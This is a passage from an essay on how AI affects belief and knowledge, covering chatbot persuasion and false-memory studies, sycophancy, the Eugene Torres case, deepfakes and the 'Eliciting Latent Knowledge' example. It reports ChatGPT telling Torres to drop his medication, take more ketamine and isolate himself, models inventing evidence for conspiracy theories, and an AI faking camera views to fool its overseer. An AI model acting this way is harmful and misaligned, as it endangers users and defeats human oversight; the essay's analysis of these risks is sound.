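Conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk some of them out of it by responding to each person's reasons, while the control group discussed something neutral. People knew they were talking to an AI. After an average of eight minutes, belief had fallen 16.8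 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the people who talked about their theory came to think it was more likely false than true. The effect showed no sign of fading after two months. It lasted much better than the political effects, perhaps because people don't easily forget what explains a strange photograph once they've learned it, while an opinion about tax policy has no such fact to support it.

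Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage when AI tries to persuade people. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when arguing for it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as the unguarded one in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference.

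People also preferred the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. This isn't very surprising, since it was supporting an idea they already half believed. One participant gave a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation about what the trails behind aircraft really are.

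That second conversation was part of the design because, for ethical reasons, everyone the AI had deceived had to be corrected straight afterwards. On average, the correction left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. This shows that people can recover if someone tells them exactly what was false, but not how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, which people may not get outside an experiment.

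Costello and colleagues also tried instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Both fell partly because the model ended up arguing against some of the theories it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which psychologists call paltering. Checking each sentence would not catch this, because each may be true.

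The effect varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, mostly argued against the theories or refused, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So whether an AI will argue someone into a conspiracy theory depends a good deal on how its developer trained it.

An AI has fewer facts to draw on when an event has only just happened. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI reduced people's belief in their conspiracy theory by about 7 points compared with the control group, and by about 6 compared with reading a list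 of the known facts. In the Trump case, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman, the AI relied more on advising caution and asking people what evidence would change their minds.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months later, people who had talked to the AI about the Trump shooting were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. But those who had talked about Kirk were just as inclined as the control group to suspect a conspiracy behind an attack on a church a few weeks later.

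### Remembering things that did not happen

In all these experiments, people could still compare what the AI told them with what they remembered. But psychologists knew long before chatbots that memory can be influenced too. Elizabeth Loftus showed in the 1970s that the wording of a question about a car accident changes how fast witnesses remember the cars going. In later experiments, researchers falsely convinced a minority of adults that they had got lost in a shopping mall as children.

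*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot makes false memories more likely. The researchers showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the place where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

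Some people answered these questions in a written survey, and others answered them to a chatbot that followed a script. A third group talked to a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone said there was a camera by the car, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' car and possibly their faces. The control group saw no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

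| Questioning after the video | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot using a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition, and people were about twice as confident in them. Their confidence in true memories was no different from the control group's, so the questioning had not made them more confident in all their memories.

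The false memories from the chatbot were still there a week later, but the gap between the chatbot group and the control group had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16. The control group had started to misremember more without the chatbot, partly through ordinary forgetting and perhaps because the first memory test had mentioned the same details.

The experiment also doesn't show that machines are better than people at planting memories, because there was no human interviewer to compare them with. A police officer who praised every wrong answer might plant just as many false memories. Unlike earlier software, though, the language model could automatically praise and elaborate on any answer.

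Edited pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok (2024) showed people photographs, then later showed them either the same photographs or versions that AI had altered or turned into short videos. Videos made from altered photographs had the strongest effect, with about twice as many false memories as in the control group. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A phone can automatically remove strangers from the background of a picture, and someone who looks at it a year later may remember an empty street. If a crime took place there, that person might give inaccurate testimony.

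The same laboratory reported in 2025 that chatbots which slipped falsehoods into a discussion of an article made people misremember the article. That supports the earlier result, but a repeat of the robbery experiment by an independent team would be more convincing. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that a chatbot can also improve memory. People who watched a staged crime and then gave the chatbot a brief first account remembered more in a later interview. Recalling something soon afterwards tends to strengthen the memory, so whether a chatbot helps or harms memory probably depends on how it asks its questions.

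### Eugene Torres and the false universe

The experiments so far lasted minutes and ended with the researchers explaining what they had done. Some people talk to a chatbot for many hours a day without any such explanation. In June 2025 the New York Times reported on one of them, Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May, after a difficult break-up, he began asking it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation.

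ChatGPT replied that many people sense something staged about reality, and its answers became much stranger over the next week. It told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them from within. It also wrote that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape by detaching his mind from it.

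Torres told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking, and it advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have minimal contact with other people. He followed the advice. He also asked whether he could fly if he jumped off a nineteen-storey building. ChatGPT answered that he would not fall if he truly and wholly believed he could fly.

When Torres became suspicious and accused ChatGPT of lying, it replied that it had manipulated him and twelve other people, and told him to expose it. He believed this too, and contacted journalists. But this confession was no more trustworthy than ChatGPT's earlier claims. A language model has no record of other people's conversations, and ChatGPT had again produced text that matched what Torres suspected.

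Torres became convinced that his surroundings weren't real, and this didn't require any control over what he saw or heard. His flat and the streets outside looked the same as they had in April. His error was the reverse of the one in a sceptical scenario, where the victim trusts surroundings that are false.

Two features of chatbots help explain how a conversation can go this far. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. As a result, chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot also generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a longer conversation gives it more to continue. If the first fifty pages treat the user as a soul in a false world, a reply that continues the story fits better than one that abandons it.

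### Agreement as evidence

It is tempting to think that this could only happen to somebody who reasons badly. Bayes' theorem shows where the mistake lies. It is easiest to apply using odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees | claim is true) / P(chatbot agrees | claim is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that his world is false, so the odds are 1 to 99. He mentions the idea to a chatbot, and it agrees. He assumes that a chatbot is four times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, so he multiplies the odds by four. He does the same after a second and a third agreement:

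1/99 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/99

Odds of 64 to 99 are a probability of 64/163, or about 39%. Two more agreements would take him past 90%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the likelihood ratio of four is wrong. A chatbot that agrees with everything is as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one, so the ratio is 1, and he should stay at 1% however many times it agrees. Even with a more honest chatbot, he shouldn't multiply by four each time, because repeated answers from the same source aren't independent.

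Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideal reasoner, who always updates beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. Even this user could become dangerously confident of something false, and the chatbot's sycophancy contributed to it. Neither preventing the chatbot from inventing facts nor informing the user that it might be sycophantic eliminated the problem.

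A chatbot can mislead a user with only true facts. Suppose it finds ten facts that bear on his theory, three for and seven against, and mentions only the three. If each of the three is four times as likely to turn up when the theory is true as when it is false, and he takes them for a fair sample, his confidence in the theory again rises from 1% to 39%. If he had seen all ten, and the seven were equally strong evidence against the theory, his confidence would have fallen far below 1%. GPT-4o used this kind of paltering when it was instructed to be accurate.

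More surprisingly, a warning doesn't solve the problem. In their 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described how this can happen. In their example, a judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor chooses a test that comes out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it. But a defendant who tests positive is still 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent.

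The judge's beliefs are right on average, but that doesn't help an innocent defendant who tests positive. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot selects its evidence can discount that evidence by a sensible amount and still be badly wrong in some conversations.

The simulation shows that a delusional spiral doesn't require irrationality, but it can't show how often real spirals happen this way. A real user can also ask other people, and a friend's view that the idea is absurd is better evidence than any amount of agreement from a chatbot that always agrees. This is one reason ChatGPT's advice to Torres to avoid other people was so dangerous.

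### Hallucinating with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks users play a part in the falsehoods that AI produces. The usual description, that the AI "hallucinates", treats them as merely an audience. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and the tools they rely on. The best-known example is Otto, a man with memory loss imagined by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto writes everything down in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory, so Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind.

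If the notebook contains a mistake, Otto will misremember. Osler thinks people who routinely use a chatbot to think, remember and tell their life story are open to the same kind of error. A chatbot can also develop a person's own false belief, whereas a notebook can only record it. Her example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his AI companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed.

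According to Osler, people use a chatbot as a tool for thinking, but it also answers them like another person. People have always checked their beliefs against one another, and a belief feels more real when someone else shares it. A chatbot can make a belief feel more real in the same way without having an independent view of the world.

A delusion may never literally be spread across a person and a machine. When the conversation ends, Chail has the crossbow, and only he believes anything about the Queen. Critics of distributed cognition would say that the chatbot influences his mind without being part of it. Whoever is right, Chail and the chatbot each built on what the other had said, so reading only the chatbot's false statements would give a poor idea of how his false belief developed.

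### How often this happens

The best figures come from records of real conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be roughly 560,000 people.

That alarming number doesn't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, so a group of 800 million users would include many people with psychosis even if chatbots did no harm. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the total, researchers would need to know how many of the people counted were well before they started using it, and how many would have become ill without it.

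*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated analysis to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with a less accurate picture of the world. It found severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user were more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations.

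These rates measure the potential for distortion, not delusions. The study separately counted cases with evidence of actual harm, which were rarer. The rates are also averages across very different uses. Software development, for example, made up about 40% of the conversations and involved very little risk. Asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is very different from spending every evening discussing the nature of reality with it, though the same person can do both, as Torres did.

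The 1 in 1,300 and OpenAI's 0.07% look close, but they also aren't directly comparable because the first counts conversations and the second counts people. One person in a spiral may account for hundreds of conversations.

### Cause, trigger or accompaniment

News reports often call cases like Torres's "AI psychosis". Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, trigger it in people who were already vulnerable, or only appear in the delusions of people who were becoming ill anyway.

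Some object to the term "AI psychosis", as *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) does. Psychosis often involves hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed reported cases in 2025 and found plenty of delusions but little sign of the other symptoms. If that finding holds up, chatbots may encourage false beliefs without causing the whole illness. That would fit how they work, since a chatbot can supply reasons for a belief but can't make anyone hear voices. But the cases came largely from journalists, who may not have known which other symptoms to ask about.

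In 2023, before most of the known cases, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suggested that having such a lifelike conversation while knowing that nobody is there might be unsettling. Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, later described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot was not necessarily the cause. She had no history of psychosis, but she had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis.

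The same difficulty arises with Torres. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that could explain a break with reality, but he was taking ketamine, which can make the world feel unreal. The drug may have made the story more believable, and he took more of the drug on ChatGPT's advice.

Long conversations with an AI could also be an early symptom of mania. Somebody who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk about them at four in the morning, when a chatbot is available and most people are asleep. Following a large group of people over time, with records of their sleep and chatbot use, would help to show whether the illness or the long conversations came first. A controlled experiment on whether chatbots cause psychosis would be unethical because it would risk making people ill.

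People with delusions have long believed that radios were sending them messages or that television presenters were talking about them, and few psychiatrists would say that radio causes psychosis. Those who think AI only accompanies psychosis can point to this history, which is a good reason not to blame the newest technology just because a patient mentions it. But those patients imagined that the radio was talking to them, whereas ChatGPT did answer Torres and told him that his world was false.

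## Do recordings and instruments still give knowledge once AI can forge them?

Someone who doubts what a chatbot says about their own street can go outside and look, but they can't do that with a war abroad, an election count or the temperature at the bottom of the ocean. Nearly everything people know about distant or past events reaches them through recordings, instruments and testimony, meaning what other people tell them. A deceiver who controlled these sources could mislead people about most of the world without tampering with their eyes, ears or memories.

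### The epistemic backstop

When witnesses disagree, people look for a recording. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings also help keep witnesses honest. Anyone who tells you something implies that they mean it and know what they are talking about. People who are often insincere or mistaken get a reputation as liars or fools, and fear of that reputation gives even dishonest people a reason to tell the truth. A recording makes it much more likely that a lie will come out.

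Recordings sometimes show that what the public has been told is false. In 1974, Richard Nixon's aides were still telling the public that he had nothing to do with the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. His closest defenders turned on him, and he soon resigned.

Rini thinks recordings matter even more as a deterrent. People who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, so they describe it more carefully. In 2017 Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. Trump produced none, and Rini suggests that his hint made Comey more believable, because people knew Comey had testified aware that tapes might exist.

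Rini expects trouble when people start to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Suppose a politician says something offensive in a live video interview, and her staff claim that an actor impersonated her with face-swapping software. Experts argue for weeks about a blink or a lip movement, and in the end people believe whichever side they already supported. Rini calls this a backstop crisis. She fears that after several of these crises, recordings would no longer settle arguments, and people would have less reason to be careful about what they say.

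Rini once saw a painting of a Greek temple she had visited in Sicily, and something about it looked wrong. A photograph showed her that the painter had changed the angle to improve the composition. She trusted the photograph over the painting because a camera records what is in front of it, while a painter can put in whatever he likes. If people came to regard videos as they regard paintings, a video would count only as more testimony and could not settle a dispute between witnesses.

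Rini's account of how recordings correct lies is convincing. Her claim that they also deter lies is harder to assess. She suspects that people give false testimony less often than they did before recording became common, but she has no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could get them. People also trust their friends' accounts of dinners that nobody filmed. Rini accepts that recordings mainly protect testimony about public events, so losing that protection would probably damage politics more than friendship.

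### How forgeries weaken genuine videos

Forgeries make genuine videos less informative, even for viewers who react sensibly. The philosopher Don Fallis bases his account of the threat from deepfakes on this point in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). In *Real Fakes* (2022), Harris explains it with Fallis's example of the coral snake, whose coloured bands warn predators that it is venomous. Some harmless king snakes have similar bands. The more of these king snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the bands, even though coral snakes are as venomous as before.

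The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If she did, there is a 90% chance that a video of it will appear. If she didn't, there is a 1% chance that a convincing forgery will appear. Then a video does appear:

P(bribe | video) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 91%

Suppose forgery becomes easier, and the chance of a fake video of an innocent minister rises. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such cases. In 100 of them the minister is guilty, and there is a genuine video in 90 of those.

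| Chance of a forgery if she is innocent | Genuine videos | Forged videos | Confidence after seeing a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The genuine videos are the same in every row. In the last row, a video is no evidence either way, because it is as likely to appear if she is innocent as if she is guilty.

Looking closely at the video helps only a little. Volunteers in the experiment by Shykula and colleagues identified 52.6% of generated clips but also mistook 24% of real ones for generated. If you were as accurate as they were and judged this video real, your confidence that it was real would rise from 25% to about 35% in the 30% case.

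Harris argues that the threat to knowledge comes from how likely convincing fakes of the relevant kind are to turn up, which depends on people's motives as well as their tools. The mere possibility of forgery isn't enough, since film studios could fake almost anything long before AI. Many people would like to fake a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake her saying something dull. The same software can therefore ruin a video of the slur as evidence while leaving the dull one almost as good as before. So the total number of deepfakes in the world doesn't determine the figure in the first column. According to a count that Rini quotes, 96% of the deepfakes online in 2019 were pornographic, and those are little help in judging whether a video of a minister's speech is genuine.

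### Fake barns and forged scans

Some philosophers think a true belief with good evidence behind it can still fall short of knowledge when there are fakes nearby. Alvin Goldman published the standard example in 1976 and credited it to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but he is unaware that the district is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, and that he happens to be looking at the only real barn. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been wrong.

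*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) gives a similar example set in a hospital. A radiologist called Derek is checking a batch of lung scans, and a hacker has used AI to add tumours to all but one. Derek opens the untouched scan and correctly concludes that this patient has no tumour, but he is as lucky as Henry. The case is plausible. Matthews reports that when researchers tested radiologists on forged scans, the radiologists failed to spot the fake tumours 90% of the time, and the forgeries still misled them 60% of the time after they learned that some of the scans were fake.

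Suppose instead that the hacker altered only one scan in the batch, and Derek opened a different one. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows what it shows. Duncan Pritchard holds that someone who knows a thing could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. He measures "easily" by how little would have to change, not by probability. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for a losing ticket to have won. By that standard, one forged scan is enough to prevent Derek from knowing what his scan shows. Matthews argues that a few convincing deepfakes online would likewise prevent people from gaining knowledge from genuine videos there. John Greco's theory allows an ability to fail occasionally. Matthews interprets it as implying that Derek has knowledge if one scan in the batch is forged, but not if nearly all of them are.

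The barn case fits a batch of scans better than it fits most video, because Derek has no way to tell which scans the hacker reached. A broadcaster's checks make a fake on its own website much less likely than in a clip picked at random from the internet. Harris compares relying on such a source to letting children collect Halloween sweets only from houses the family trusts, even if strangers elsewhere are poisoning them. A feed of clips from unknown accounts is much more like the barn case.

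Henry has also never heard of fake barns, while most people have heard of deepfakes. His belief is reasonable, and he lacks knowledge only because of bad luck. Someone who believes the clips in a feed despite knowing that half are fake is being unreasonable, and Fallis's arithmetic is enough to show why. It also isn't certain that Henry lacks knowledge, since Matthews cites studies in which some people said that he does know.

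For most purposes, the probability that a scan is genuine matters more than whether believing it counts as knowledge. If a hacker has altered one scan in a thousand, Derek can be 99.9% confident that his patient's scan is untouched. He should base the treatment on that probability, whichever philosopher is right about whether he knows the scan is genuine.

### "Everybody fakes"

People have faked photographs since the early days of photography. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, uses this history to answer the fiercest warnings about deepfakes, which assume that recordings used to be trustworthy because they were hard to fake. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which the sitter's dead relatives seemed to appear, made by exposing the same plate more than once. After his trial in 1869, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph from then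 on. In 1871 Eugène Appert hired actors to re-enact atrocities by the Paris Commune, stuck the heads of real Communards onto their bodies and sold the results as genuine. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'", and film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles in that year's Spanish-American War.

Newspaper photographs became more reliable without becoming harder to alter. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher, who describes how news photographers began to build their professional reputation on telling the truth and to use "faker" as an insult. He concludes that people trust recordings because of social rules like these, not because of the technology.

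This leads him to reject Rini's contrast between trusting a camera and trusting a person. He prefers a view that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg developed for instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on many strangers having designed, tested and maintained it properly, rather than on any one person's word. Recordings depend on strangers in the same way. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules that make recordings reliable, but so do misleading edits and old footage with a false caption. Deepfakes therefore make an imperfect practice somewhat worse. He argues that anyone who says they destroy it must also say that photographs never gave people knowledge, given how common fakes have been.

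Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and pointed to a crude 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head did not sit properly on its neck. He also said that a good deepfake needed a large collection of images and considerable computing power. LTX 2.3, which generated the clips that Shykula's volunteers took for real, started from a single frame. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also doubted that the technology was well suited to making believable political falsehoods, and that doubt needs testing again on newer software.

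The historical argument doesn't depend on the quality of the fakes, and Rini partly answered it in 2020 by giving reasons why video could differ from photographs. These include that people find video more gripping, and that AI can make fakes to order and in bulk, enough to make people give up on finding out what happened. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. That settled the matter because nobody could have forged two matching videos so quickly, which we can no longer safely assume.

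Her last reason seems the strongest. Photographs may have remained credible after Photoshop partly because people could check them against video. In 2019, for example, when a strange photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for footage to find out whether it was real. Rini made the same point in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), where she described society as falling from one ledge to the next and said, "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one."

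Habgood-Coote could answer that people don't need any one source as a foundation, because, as he suggests in a footnote, different sources may check one another. But his own theory gives a reason to worry. Social rules work when somebody can punish those who break them. A newspaper can sack a photographer who fakes a picture, but someone who posts a fake from an anonymous account can delete the account the next day and avoid punishment. If he is right that trust in recordings comes from social rules, it should survive in newsrooms and laboratories and do badly in feeds full of strangers.

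### The liar's dividend

Forgery also helps guilty people who have forged nothing, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend." Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* gives the example of a public figure who insists that a compromising video is a deepfake.

A false accusation of forgery can do harm even when the accuser believes it. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents thought he was dead and the army had faked the video. He later reappeared, and the video was probably real, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

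In the largest test of the liar's dividend, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Participants learned about a politician's real scandal, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. Among people who had read about the scandal, the false denial won back some support and worked better than an apology or silence, but it had little effect on those who had seen a video.

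This result supports Rini's view that recordings act as a backstop, because people found video much harder to explain away than a written report. It doesn't support her fear that recordings will soon lose that role, but the researchers ran these experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, so someone should repeat them now.

It is easier to make people doubt video in general. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to call the videos fake, including the real ones, but no better at spotting fakes. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deepfake was more likely to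 leave people unsure than to fool them, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

These effects appeared in survey answers given minutes after a single clip. The research review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes an abundance of speculative literature on what deepfakes could do to society. If Rini's argument is right, years of living with deepfakes will make people lie more, but nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

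### When one system controls every camera

The forgers discussed so far had to compete with other people's genuine recordings. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) imagined a case without such competition in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report for the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond by operating the machinery in its vault. The owner can't follow everything the AI does, so he judges its work by whether the camera still shows the diamond. But a picture of the diamond in front of the lens would look the same to him. If the AI chooses its actions by how the result will look on camera, it may put up a picture instead of protecting the diamond.

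The natural response is to install more cameras, and perhaps a scale under the diamond. This helps only if the AI can't interfere with them. The bribery example shows why. With a 30% chance of forgery, a video is three times as likely if the minister is guilty as if she is innocent, so it multiplies the odds of her guilt by three. If four people with no connection to one another each produce a video, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to

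1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9

or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. If one source produced all four, and would have produced all four or none, they are worth no more than a single video, and the probability stays at 25%. A hundred more from the same source would not change it.

Attackers have already forged instrument readings without advanced AI. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) analyses Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges.

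In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters. He had been suspicious of an email sent in the chief financial officer's name, but then he joined a video call where he saw and heard convincing fakes of the officer and several other colleagues. Each familiar face seemed to confirm the others, but the same fraudsters had made them all.

The philosopher Barry Stroud compared the victim of a sceptical scenario to someone locked in a room full of television sets, trying to find out what is happening outside. Switching on another set won't help. The Arup employee, by contrast, could have checked what he was seeing by ringing a colleague on a number he already had.

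### Signatures and watermarks

One technical remedy is to have cameras sign their pictures. The camera computes a short code from the image file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so viewers can see what somebody changed and with which software.

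A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, because a camera will sign a photograph of actors, or of a screen showing a deepfake. A signature is also unreliable if the camera isn't secure. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got a Z6 III to sign an image that the camera had not taken. A missing signature proves very little, because most cameras don't add one and many websites remove it.

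Tools for signing pictures and videos have spread faster than the habit of checking the signatures. Leica, Nikon and Sony have sold cameras that can sign pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phone has attached credentials to photographs from its camera app since 2025. OpenAI adds them to the images and videos its models generate. But for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the Washington Post posted a Sora video with credentials on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this. A Californian law passed that year gives large platforms until January 2027 to start showing credentials. In 2026, most people probably still judge most videos without any signature to check.

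Watermarks can help identify fakes. The generator makes tiny changes to an image that people can't see but a detector can. Google said in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion items with its version, SynthID. Finding that mark is good evidence that Google's software made or altered the picture. But a missing mark does little to show that a picture is real, because the forger may have used another company's generator, or an open one with the watermark switched off.

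Forgers can also remove watermarks. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) describes an attack that adds random noise to a marked image and has another AI model clean it up, which destroys the mark and leaves the picture looking much the same. Copying a watermark onto a genuine photograph may be more useful to a liar, who can then present the mark as evidence that the photograph is fake. Watermarks are therefore more useful against careless people, who share a great many fakes, than against a determined forger.

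### Independent channels and meeting in person

Checking several sources is an older remedy. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed it, so anyone who checked could see that the claim was false. To fake all of that, a forger would have had to corrupt many people and companies with no reason to cooperate.

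Agreement between sources is evidence that an event happened only to the extent that the sources are independent. A hundred websites may have copied one clip. AI can also invent witnesses. Harris includes social media bots among his "fake people", and one operator may run a thousand of them. Many important events have only one witness. Journalists and open-source investigators routinely compare footage with satellite images, weather records and other people's videos, but this takes hours or days, and Farid complained that most of the audience has gone within 20 minutes.

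People can check an alarming call from a relative by hanging up and calling back on a number they already know. In December 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word for such calls. Both methods help show who is on the line, unless a criminal has taken over the relative's phone or learned the word, but they don't show whether what the relative says is true.

Meeting someone in person avoids the recording altogether. No existing AI can put a convincing physical copy of your sister in the chair opposite you and have it answer questions about your childhood, so a meeting is stronger evidence of who someone is than any video call. Your sister could still be lying, or a fake video could have fooled her.

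Some employers have started to insist on in-person meetings again. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person interview for job applicants. Courts still prefer witnesses whom lawyers can question face to face. Nobody can meet everyone they need to believe, but two people who have met once can agree on a secret word or exchange cryptographic keys, which lets them recognise each other remotely afterwards.

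## Could a superintelligence build a deception that nobody inside could detect?

Meeting your sister in person is good evidence of who she is only if the meeting is real. A machine that could simulate the room, her face and the feel of her hand could fake the meeting. Existing headsets and implants are far from able to do this, but a superintelligence might invent better ones. The technology it would need depends on whether the person it deceives still has a living brain.

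### A living brain or a simulated one

The brain in a vat is still a living brain, but a more radical deceiver could simulate the brain along with the world. The person would then be a sim, someone whose mind is part of the simulation. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, calls this a pure simulation and uses "biosims" for living beings connected to a simulated world.

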